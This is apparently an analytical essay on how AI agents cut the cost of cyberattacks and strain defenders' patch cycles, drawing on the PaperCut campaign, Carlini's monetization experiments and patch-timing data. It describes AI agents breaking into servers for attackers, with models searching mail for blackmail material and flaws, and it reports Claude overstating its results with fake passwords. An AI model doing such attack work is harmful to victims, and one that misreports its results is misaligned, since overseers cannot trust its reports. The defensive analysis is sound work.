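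Suppose a skilled attacker who spends 50 hours on a small company has a 10% chance of stealing $20,000. The expected gain is $2,000, but at $60 an hour the work costs $3,000, so he leaves the company alone. If an AI agent can do the same work for $20, the expected gain is 100 times the cost.

| | Skilled person | Equally good AI agent | Much worse AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $3,000 | $20 | $20 |
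| Chance of success | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected gain | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Expected profit | −$1,000 | $1,980 | $0 |

The agent could be a hundred times less likely to succeed than the person and still break even. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) base their argument on this in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They say security has relied for over a decade on attackers being short of skilled labor, and that agents working in parallel on thousands of small targets need only a low success rate to profit. They expect the worst effects on old or unusual systems that nobody used to bother attacking.

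Cheaper attacks also let attackers choose victims using weaker clues. Herley calculated that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the attacker needs a clue 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. But if AI makes each attack 100 times cheaper, only one in 2,000 has to succeed, and a clue five times as common among good targets is enough.

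Defenses that work by making crime unprofitable have to improve a great deal as attacks get cheaper. If the work cost the attacker $1,500 per account, a bank could eliminate his profit by stopping a quarter of the thefts. At $20, the bank would have to stop 99%. Herley also suggested setting up fake accounts to waste attackers' effort. One fake for each real account would be enough to eliminate the profit of an attacker who spends $1,500 on each, but it would take 99 if he spends $20. AI could perhaps produce convincing fakes cheaply too.

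Competition will limit some of these profits. Attackers who run the same model may well pick the same victims, and if 100 of them can rob the small company equally well, each can expect $20 and only breaks even. This discourages further attackers, but the company still faces the hundred who are already trying to rob it.

Zhuo and colleagues make an argument without studying actual criminals, and they assume failure has almost no downside for an attacker. That is often true, but a large campaign is easier to notice than a small one, and one failed attempt can give an attacker away. They also say little about how an attacker turns access into money.

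### Blackmail, browser extensions and the price of trying

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested the idea with real models. They argue that language models could give attackers the breadth of mass attacks and the depth of targeted ones at once. Ransomware locks every victim's files because nearly everybody wants them back, even though many victims would pay more to protect something else.

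Their model of an attack's value is

profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and exploiting it.

Breaking into a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers therefore concentrated on popular programs, and so did the researchers who look for flaws to fix them. Language models could lower the cost of finding a flaw in an obscure program and raise the profit from each victim.

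Carlini and colleagues tried several versions of this, partly on half a million old emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001:

| Task | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in the Enron emails | over 600, compared with about 300 for an ordinary program | $60–$100, compared with $1.50 |
| Describe the relationships of 150 employees | one extramarital affair | several thousand dollars |
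| Search a million web images for private financial records | 12 images | about $10,000 |
| Find flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions | 19 real flaws, 3 of them serious | $270 |

The models could do work that used to require a person, but mostly at a loss. The 12 images cost more than $800 each. The password search was profitable only if each password was worth more than about 40 cents, and people emailed passwords more freely in Enron's day than they do now. Each serious flaw in an extension cost $90 to find, and since no extension had more than 1,000 users, an attacker would need to make at least nine cents per user to break even. The attacker would also have to pay someone to check the model's 54 reports, 35 of which were wrong. Carlini and colleagues concluded that these attacks were still too expensive but would become profitable as models got cheaper.

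Models have become much cheaper since then. In another of the experiments, a model used about a million tokens, costing $3, to fill in a $500 transfer on a bank's website. DeepSeek V4-Pro now costs $1.19 for a hundred million tokens of agent work, about 1/250 as much per token, partly because of discounts for rereading the same material. If a cheap current model is as good as the ones from early 2025, the search of 200 extensions would cost a dollar or two.

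But the bank experiment also shows why access doesn't always make a thief money. The real bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients, so the thief would have spent his $3 and received nothing.

The case that AI labor exposes more people to blackmail is weaker than the case that it exposes obscure software to attack. Carlini later argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that there is very likely something to blackmail every person with, and that a model with access to a person's computer could find it. In the Enron experiment, a model read the mail of 150 people and found one affair. It was asked only about relationships, and these were work emails, so a search of someone's phone might find more, but this result is far from enough to show that every person could be blackmailed.

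More worryingly, only one developer responded and fixed anything when Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws from the extension experiment. Most of these programs had users but nobody actively defending them, much like the trailing-edge organizations with too few security staff.

### PaperCut

In late summer 2026, one attacker used AI agents against hundreds of organizations. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, reconstructed the campaign. The attacker targeted PaperCut, a program that schools, offices and libraries use to manage printing. Its maker had released patches for two flaws on August 27, but many organizations had not installed them four days later.

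| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker starts with an empty workspace |
| August 31, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organization in Australia |
| August 31, 21:00 | Full control of that organization's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | The main campaign starts and reaches 11 organizations in 26 seconds |
| September 1, 09:30 | 78 organizations |
| September 1, 23:12 | More than 223 servers |
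| September 2, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, for a total of at least 440 servers |

The attacker, who probably spoke Russian, ran hundreds of agents on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which makes open-weight models. The agents helped work out how to exploit the flaws, practiced on a copy of the software, and then attacked the real servers. GreyNoise linked the 440 servers to 395 named organizations in 48 countries, and could not identify the owners of some others. Schools, universities and other educational organizations ran 204 of the servers, nearly half.

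GreyNoise told SC Media, in *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, that nearly all the tasks in the PaperCut attacks were autonomous, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". Blackpoint, the security company that found the attacker's files on an unprotected server, is more cautious. Its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) says the files are not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation. It describes a person giving instructions and interrupting long jobs, while AI wrote programs, handled failures and kept notes so later sessions could continue the work. In Blackpoint's view, AI removed much of the human effort from a familiar kind of attack.

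Much of that effort went into handling failures. On September 1 the campaign sorted 291 failed targets by cause. An ordinary program can retry a failed attempt, but someone has to work out why 161 servers gave no result and 56 others refused a change. AI helped diagnose the problems, change the software and retry each group. One correction completed the work on eight more servers. The number of break-ins roughly doubled between the night of September 1 and the following afternoon, although part of the increase may have come from new targets.

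Neither company estimates what the campaign cost. If 500 agents had each used 100 million tokens a day for two days at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price, the tokens would have cost about $1,200, or less than $3 per server. At that price, a school's print server can be worth attacking even if the attacker gains little from it.

But the deeper the attacker tried to go, the fewer victims he reached:

| Result | All servers | Education |
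|---|---|---|
| Broken into | 440 | 204 |
| Passwords or other credentials taken | 280 | 129 |
| More sensitive system secrets taken | 147 | 67 |
| Full control of the organization's network | 12 | 7 |

The attacker took full control of only 12 victims, less than 3% of the servers. Those takeovers took between five minutes and about two and a half hours, with a high school in the United States falling in seven minutes. Ordinary defenses stopped some of the other attempts. A standard commercial firewall defeated at least one, and Blackpoint's records show that security software or missing permissions blocked others. The attacker also left many compromised servers alone for days, so we can't tell how many more organizations he could have taken over.

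The agents made mistakes that a careful criminal would try to avoid. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to stay out of, beginning with Russia and China, but 20 of the servers were in countries on the list, including nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China. GreyNoise doesn't know why, but Blackpoint found a later instruction to exclude South Africa, Brazil and two other countries from further stages, so the attacker may have noticed the mistakes.

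GreyNoise thinks schools are among the victims mainly because so many of them use PaperCut, so the victim list doesn't prove that AI has made schools worth attacking. Criminals had also exploited PaperCut in earlier campaigns, some of which ended in extortion, and Code Red reached hundreds of thousands of machines in 2001 without any AI. Breaking into every server with the same flaw is a breadth attack, which already took little effort. The new part was that agents then worked on individual networks whose settings differed. The agents didn't finish that work for most victims, so the campaign is better evidence that AI makes breadth attacks faster than that it lets attackers work deep into individual networks with little effort.

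### Two campaigns that went less well

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so people had to check them.

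A government would have paid people to attack these targets anyway. The campaign therefore doesn't show AI exposing neglected victims, though it does suggest that Carlini and colleagues were too quick to expect little benefit for well-funded attackers. One critic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* said that AI probably lowers labor costs but doesn't rewrite the rules. That may be right for a spy agency, but a small company that was safe only because labor was expensive loses that protection when labor costs fall.

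An AI agent was much less successful in a case from May 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who went after more than 460 targets, partly with an AI agent and partly by hand. The agent, also running a DeepSeek model, first looked at 84 installations of one program and found a single vulnerable copy, but its settings prevented the attack. The agent dropped the program because it was too rare and picked a more popular one. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations in China, checked around 40, and found three vulnerable versions, but could not get into any of them.

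Working by hand, the same attacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes, which seems a lot for 40 systems. It also says the agent came close to succeeding and failed because the targets happened to have safer settings, which may be true, but real organizations use those settings.

| Campaign | Targets | Break-ins |
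|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's case, 2025 | about 30 | a small number |
| Unit 42's case, by AI | part of the 460 | none |
| Unit 42's case, by hand | part of the 460 | 14 systems or organizations |
| PaperCut, 2026 | more than 500 | at least 440 servers |

The PaperCut attacker did so much better partly because he had newly published flaws and a list of servers likely to have them. Four months of progress in AI may also have helped, but a comparison of two attackers can't separate these causes.

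Three campaigns are also a poor sample. Researchers could describe two of them in detail because the attackers' files were open to anyone on the Internet. In Unit 42's case, the agent exposed the files by sharing the attacker's whole home folder when he asked it to start a file server. More careful attackers may be doing better without anyone writing about them, and many others must have failed too early for anyone to notice.

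### What attackers still lack

Herley argued that turning access to a victim's computer into money is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves use "money mules", people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule can make only one or two payments before the bank notices. Herley concluded that thieves were limited by how many mules they could recruit, not by how many passwords they could steal, and he noted that stolen bank logins sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. AI agents could steal more logins, but they can't open bank accounts in person.

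Extortion avoids some of these difficulties because the victim sends the money and can be told to use cryptocurrency. Someone still has to convince the victim to pay, agree on a price and turn the proceeds into spendable money without leading the police to the gang. If that takes a trusted person 20 hours per victim, extorting all 395 PaperCut victims would take 7,900 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to do anything like this or to pass his access on to other criminals. If many attackers produce more access than other criminals can use, its price should fall, and most victims may never be contacted.

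AI can probably handle much of a scammer's correspondence with victims. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley proposed that scammers write absurd letters on purpose to put off people who would become suspicious before paying, because each reply leads to a long correspondence. If an AI agent can carry on that correspondence for a few cents, scammers no longer need to put these people off. They can write believable letters and pursue victims they used to avoid.

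The risk of arrest doesn't fall with the price of labor. It may even rise, since more victims give more police forces a reason to investigate, and agents that ignore a list of forbidden countries could hack a victim in one the attacker particularly wanted to avoid. If each break-in has a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake that exposes the attacker, 440 break-ins have a 36% chance of exposing him. He could have people check the agents' work, but then the number of people he trusts would limit him again. Arresting one such attacker would also prevent more crime than it used to, provided he lives somewhere the police can reach him.

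These limits apply to attackers who want money. A spy only needs to read the files, and a vandal only needs to delete them, so neither has to launder money, negotiate or find victims who can pay. Cheap labor therefore removes one of the few limits they faced.

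## Can defenders respond as fast as AI-assisted attackers strike?

An attacker's AI agents began breaking into PaperCut servers on August 31, 2026, by exploiting two flaws. Patches for both had been available for four days, but the victims hadn't installed them. AI speeds up some parts of a defender's response far more than others, so the slow parts increasingly determine how long people stay exposed.

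### Six stages of a response

To protect people from a new flaw, defenders have to find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix, test the fix, release it and install it on every affected machine. Suppose that this takes 50 days for some program, and that AI then makes finding flaws and writing fixes 100 times faster:

| Stage | Days before AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 10 | 0.10 |
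| Confirm it | 3 | 3 |
| Write a fix | 5 | 0.05 |
| Test the fix | 5 | 5 |
| Release it | 7 | 7 |
| Install it | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 35.15 |

Finding and fixing used to take 15 days and now take less than four hours, but the whole response is only 1.4 times as fast. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

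1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is 0.3 and s is 100, which gives a speedup of 1.42. Running more AI copies barely improves this, because 35 days would remain even if finding and fixing took no time. Cutting installation from 20 days to one would save 19 days, which is more than AI saves in the table.

AI copies can also help with some of the other stages, such as reproducing a reported crash or running thousands of tests at once. But they can do little about a monthly release schedule, a manager who has to approve each change, or a hospital ward that can't restart its computers until the weekend.

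Some of the 50 days are also more dangerous than others. While a flaw is secret, attackers have to discover it themselves. Once the patch is out, they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, so unpatched machines become easier targets. Each flaw that defenders find and fix therefore starts a race between attackers and the people who have to install the patch.

Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, describes a case in which attackers must have acted before many defenders did. An AI agent run by the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

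### How the average fell below zero

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, tracks when attackers start exploiting a flaw, counted from the day its patch comes out. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the earliest and most recent averages, and SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the ones in between.

| Year | Average time to exploit |
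|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

A negative average means attackers typically started before the patch existed. The average can fall without anybody attacking faster. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, five as zero-days, 16 days before the patch, and five 14 days after it. The average is −1 day. If seven of the next year's ten flaws are zero-days and the timing of each kind stays the same, the average falls to −7 days. Owners of machines with the other three flaws still have two weeks to install the patch.

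For a while, attackers exploited a growing share of these flaws before a patch was available. The share was 70% in 2023 (97 of 138 flaws), up from 61% or 62% in earlier years, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* adds that the date of the first attack is often uncertain, and that defenders have become better at detecting zero-days. Some of the fall in time to exploitation may therefore come from early attacks that nobody would have noticed in 2018.

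AI agents can't explain most of the fall either, because the average had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, and attackers rarely used agents before 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider even 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful break-ins that year still came from human mistakes and badly run systems.

Someone deciding how quickly to install patches can learn more from how soon attackers exploit flaws that already have one. Attackers exploited 41 such flaws in 2023. CPO Magazine reports that they exploited 12% of them within a day of the patch's release, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. An organization that always installed patches within a week would have been ahead of the attackers on about 70% of these flaws, while one that took a month would have been ahead on 44%. Installing patches quickly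 was still well worth the effort in 2023, even though most flaws exploited that year were zero-days.

The security company Rapid7 avoids the problem of negative numbers by measuring how long flaws take to enter a catalog of exploited flaws kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows that the median time fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. The mean is much higher because attackers take months to exploit some flaws.

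AI probably matters more in the figures for 2026. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, or about 17.6 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 10.6 a month. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from roughly 2.6 to 6.6 a month. Google's researchers suggest as a possibility that attackers are using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google and Mandiant had found an AI system that exploited patched flaws with no human involvement.

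The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed exploitation, estimates that the average fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, and forecasts that it will reach one minute in 2027. This seems very unlikely if the average is the mean time after publication. Even if attackers exploited 999 flaws instantly and one after 30 days, the mean would be 43 minutes.

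### Attacks that begin with a rumor

Open-source projects usually discuss and review fixes in public before releasing them. Frank Li and Vern Paxson showed in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) that an attacker who watched these discussions could often learn of a flaw weeks or months before users received the patch. Few attackers had time to read the discussions of thousands of projects, but they can now use AI agents to do it.

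In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, may have seen how fast AI-assisted attackers can move. Within about ten minutes of somebody sharing a security fix for discussion, his website began receiving probes for that type of flaw. In the past, he would have expected the probes to take a few days, and releasing the fix within a week or two would have been soon enough (Willison, 2026).

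The probes alone are weak evidence, because automated programs constantly test websites for common flaws and the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is more convincing. He told his AI agents roughly what the problem was about, and they found a way to exploit it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" seems to be enough.

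If attackers need only a rumor of a flaw, they can start work while defenders are still confirming it. Warning people to prepare for an important update also shows attackers where to look. A project could avoid this by working on the fix in private, but it would lose the outside volunteers who normally check its fixes.

Two flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web, show how hard it is to keep such work private. Their identifiers began circulating on online forums on October 20, 2026, and attackers had exploits before the developers released the patches, according to Willison. Amazon detected an attempt four days before publication, so at least one attacker apparently knew about the problem before the leak. After the flaws became public, the first reported attempts came 19 minutes later, according to *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026).

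Google's Project Zero, a team that searches other companies' software for flaws, has responded by putting more pressure on those companies. It will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the software's maker, whether or not a patch exists, and plans to shorten this to 30 days in 2028, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). The deadline gives software makers a reason to test and release fixes faster, but if they miss it, attackers can learn about the flaw before users have a patch to install.

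### More flaws than people can fix

Amdahl's law describes a single flaw going through the six stages. When AI finds many flaws at once, queuing adds further delay.

Suppose a volunteer can check five reports of flaws a week and only four arrive, so she keeps up. If AI doubles the rate at which flaws are found, eight reports arrive each week and her backlog grows by three a week. After a year, 156 reports are waiting, and a new one has to wait about seven months before she reads it.

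Monthly publications of new security flaws more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. In September, experts expected 96,000 for the whole year. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the number for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

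Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck says the share they exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, while Google observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws published in the first eight months of 2026. The figures probably differ because the two companies accept different evidence of an attack. A defender who knew in advance which flaws attackers would choose could ignore nearly all the rest. But if the share stays constant when the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

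The flaws that AI finds are also worse on average. Half of them let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of them as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. About 3% of each group was rated above medium risk, so the ratings differ mainly because more of the AI-found flaws are medium risk instead of low. Google's researchers think this is largely because people point AI agents at sensitive code.

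Large companies can handle a surge by assigning more staff. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft combines the fixes for each product into one update, so its customers don't have to install 1,400 separate patches.

Most software makers can't do what Microsoft did. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, only about 4% had been fixed, though maintainers may have fixed others that Anthropic hasn't yet marked. Even if the true share were five times as high, about four in five of the flaws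 would still be unfixed.

A false vulnerability report takes a software maintainer as much work to check as a real one. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote that AI had made false reports easy to produce. Three or four members of his seven-person security team looked at each report, and each person often spent half an hour or more on it. Only about 5% of the reports that year described real vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 hours for every real vulnerability, while the people sending false reports spent perhaps a few minutes on each.

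In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because it was flooded with AI-generated spam. But AI was also producing good reports, as AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* points out. AISLE, which sells an AI security system, had reported five real flaws to curl and found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL, a program for encrypting Internet traffic, announced in one release. Maintainers who ignore AI-written reports to save time therefore risk missing real flaws.

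According to Willison, Stenberg wrote in May 2026 that every flaw found in curl in recent years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last serious one dated from October 2023. If other well-maintained programs are similar, their backlogs may be less dangerous than their length suggests, though someone still has to read the reports to find out.

AI could take over much of the checking. A maintainer might accept only reports that come with a working demonstration, and have an AI agent run the demonstration on an isolated computer. Madhavapeddy said he would welcome access to Anthropic's restricted models for OCaml. He has been using ordinary AI models, so he has been defending the project with roughly the same tools an attacker could buy.

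### How long people take to install a patch

Organizations are slow to install patches even for flaws that attackers are already using. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws in CISA's catalog after a patch came out, and 8% were still unfixed after a year. The 2025 edition looked at flaws in firewalls, remote-access systems and similar devices at the edge of a company's network. Organizations fully fixed only about 54% of these during the year, and the median time to fix them was 32 days.

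People with ordinary computers patched no faster. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues measured patching on 8.4 million machines over five years. When an exploit for a flaw came out, typically at most 14% of the vulnerable machines had the patch.

These measurements predate most of the AI agents now in use, and patching may have become faster since. But if an organization still took 55 days to patch half its machines, and each unpatched machine had the same chance of being patched each day, only 6% would be patched after five days, whereas attackers in the BeyondTrust case had started within four.

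Having more defenders doesn't directly shorten this stage, because each company has to install the patch on its own machines. A patch can also stop a system the company needs, such as payroll, and the administrator who installed it then has to explain why. An attacker doesn't take this risk and can move on to another company if an exploit fails.

### Automatic patching

The American defense research agency DARPA tested how much of the response AI could do alone. In the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted for the contest. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes these as new vulnerabilities and says finding them took four hours of computing.

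| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| In the software | 70 | unknown |
| Found | 54 | 18 |
| Patched | 43 | 11 |

The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. In the 50-day example, that speed would nearly eliminate the five days for writing a fix. The systems also did part of the confirming and testing, because they had to show that a flaw was real and that the program still worked after the repair. They patched 80% of the planted flaws they found and 61% of the 18 real ones, but 18 is too few to establish that the rates differ.

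Two months later Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. People at Google reviewed every fix before sending it. That pace is slow compared with the 45 minutes per patch in DARPA's contest, but unlike the contestants, the projects' maintainers had to deal with any problems the fixes caused.

AI agents have become much better since then. Greg Brockman's agent fixed the problems on his website within an hour. But Firefox is a more complicated program, and more than 100 people still contributed code to its repairs in the spring of 2026. It is easier to give an agent control of a personal website, where a mistake affects one person, than of a browser that many millions of people use.

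In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron imagine companies using AI to repair software they bought from someone else. The companies would no longer have to wait for the software's maker to write, test and release a fix. But the repaired program might stop working with other software, and it is unclear who would be responsible for the damage. If 1,000 customers each wrote their own patch, there would be 1,000 slightly different versions of the program, and the next official update might not work on all of them.

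### Automatic updates

Updating software without asking the user shortens the longest stage in the example. Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared four browsers in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009). Three weeks after a new release, 97% of Chrome's active users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated itself silently, Firefox asked first, and Opera made users reinstall the whole program. The browsers had different kinds of users, which may explain part of the gap. But Nappa and colleagues also found that programs with automatic updates got patched significantly faster.

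Automatic updates also let one company do the work of installation for everyone, much as Microsoft did when it turned on the Windows firewall by default. Even users who never install anything themselves then get the patch. This works well for browsers and phones. Companies are more reluctant to allow automatic updates on the servers that run their business, where an unexpected restart can stop sales or cancel appointments.

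According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy suggests a related change in which open-source projects would release every fix as soon as it was ready. Attackers who watch a project's discussions would then have less time to exploit a flaw before users could protect themselves. Users would have to accept updates far more often, and most would need automatic updates to keep up.

### Shielding a system before a patch exists

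Madhavapeddy also recommends virtual patching, in which a company that carries a website's traffic blocks requests that would exploit a flaw in the site. The site stays vulnerable, but the attack doesn't reach it. As with content filtering against worms, one description of the attack can protect all the company's customers at once, without any of them having to install anything.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, did this in December 2025 for a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages. It had filters in place shortly before the flaw became public. Two days after the announcement, Cloudflare's engineers changed how its systems inspect traffic to catch more of these attacks. A mistake in the change caused more than a quarter of the web traffic the company handled to fail for about 25 minutes.

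Virtual patching has other limits too. It filters only traffic that passes through the provider, so it can't stop an attacker who is already inside a company's network. An attacker may also phrase a request in a way the filter doesn't recognize. And someone has to know about the flaw to write the filter, so virtual patching is useless against a zero-day.

Defenders can prepare for those by limiting what an intruder can do. Coker reports that Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, advises companies to assume that attackers will get in and to measure how quickly they can contain the damage. Companies can block programs that behave suspiciously, run only approved software, and give each employee and AI agent access only to what they need. They can do all of this before anyone discovers a flaw, so the six stages don't delay it.

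Containing an attack also has slow stages, though. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which warns people about flaws in their systems. According to Symantec's analysis, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. Detection took about 1% of the total time, so better alarms could have saved very little. Letting software disconnect the affected computers as soon as it detected the attack might have saved most of a day, but the institute would have risked disconnecting its own systems over a false alarm.

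### Safer languages

Programming languages that prevent memory errors, like those that made Android safer, leave defenders with fewer flaws to fix. They also seem to make ordinary changes more reliable. Google's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that programmers undid changes written in Rust, one of these languages, about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and spent 25% less time reviewing them. More reliable changes would shorten the testing stage when defenders fix the remaining flaws.

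But new languages don't make old programs safer until someone rewrites the programs in them. AI agents have made rewriting much cheaper, but a rewritten program can have new mistakes, including ones that no language prevents, such as letting a user see another customer's account.

### The risk of a bad patch

Skipping the testing stage would save five days in the example, but some patches are faulty even when people take their time. Li and Paxson examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. Almost 5% of the security fixes harmed the software, and 7% failed to fix the flaw completely. If the same rates applied to Microsoft's 1,400 fixes in October 2026, about 70 would have caused new problems and 98 would have been incomplete. An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one, because it shows attackers where the flaw is while users believe they are safe.

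Whether an update is worth testing before installation depends on how quickly attackers move. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, an untested update has a 1% chance of crashing all of them, and a break-in costs 20 times as much as a crash. Installing the update immediately would crash 100 computers on average. Testing it first removes that risk but gives attackers five more days.

| Break-ins per day without the patch | Cost of installing now | Cost of testing for five days |
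|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 crashes | equal to 10 crashes |
| 1 | 100 crashes | equal to 100 crashes |
| 10 | 100 crashes | equal to 1,000 crashes |

At one break-in a day, installing the update immediately is as bad as testing it first. If AI lets attackers work ten times as fast, the company should install it immediately and accept that an update will sometimes crash everything. The company should test first if attackers rarely use the flaw, which is true of most flaws.

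Companies can avoid much of this dilemma by installing an update on a few machines before the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty 2024 update to only 1% of the affected computers for the first two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases. A two-hour wait is short compared with the weeks most organizations take, but it would have been too long for the PHP flaws, which attackers tried to exploit within 19 minutes.

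### Equipment that nobody can update

Some machines are very hard or impossible to patch. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 30 years, while manufacturers may support their software for a much shorter time. Industrial equipment is also hard to patch. In power plants, even scanning for flaws can disturb delicate control systems, with potentially catastrophic results, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026). An AI agent can't test a fix on such a system by trial and error, as it could on an ordinary server.

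Network equipment is easier to patch, but many organizations neglect it. Mandiant found that firewalls, routers and similar devices often run for long periods without a restart, are patched late and are sometimes missing from the list of machines an organization checks. Many also can't run ordinary security software, so an intruder can stay on them unnoticed. Attackers have repeatedly exploited old flaws in these devices without needing to find new ones. Greig reports that 14% of the flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026 were in edge and security devices.

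Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to favor attackers in the short term, although the same agents may eventually give far more people access to good security testing. Old equipment is one reason the attackers' advantage could last. If the maker of a hospital's scanner has stopped writing patches, AI might find and fix a flaw in an afternoon, but the hospital may have no safe or legal way to install the fix. It can replace the scanner or disconnect it from the network, which makes it harder for doctors to see the images.

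## What if one successful attack is catastrophic?

A hospital can restore records from backups after a ransomware attack, and a bank can refund customers who lose money to a thief. Companies can tolerate many such failures if the total cost stays low enough. By Google's count, Gmail's filters miss less than 0.1% of spam, and few people worry about what gets through. But if each attack could kill millions of people, letting through even one in a thousand would be a disaster.

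### Ten thousand attempts at a long shot

The formula for repeated break-in attempts also applies to catastrophic attacks. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, ten people who each try once have a combined 0.1% chance of causing one. If each person instead runs 1,000 AI copies that each try once, the chance rises to 63%. To get it back down to 0.1%, defenders would have to make each attempt a thousand times less likely to succeed.

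But copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the model's whole approach is hopeless and every copy fails. In the remaining 1% of cases, each attempt has a 1% chance. A single attempt still succeeds 1 time in 10,000 on average, but repetition helps much less:

| Number of attempts | Chance of a success, independent attempts | Chance of a success, same approach |
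|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for AI models that attempt problems of varying difficulty, 1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ], where E is the average over the possible values of p.

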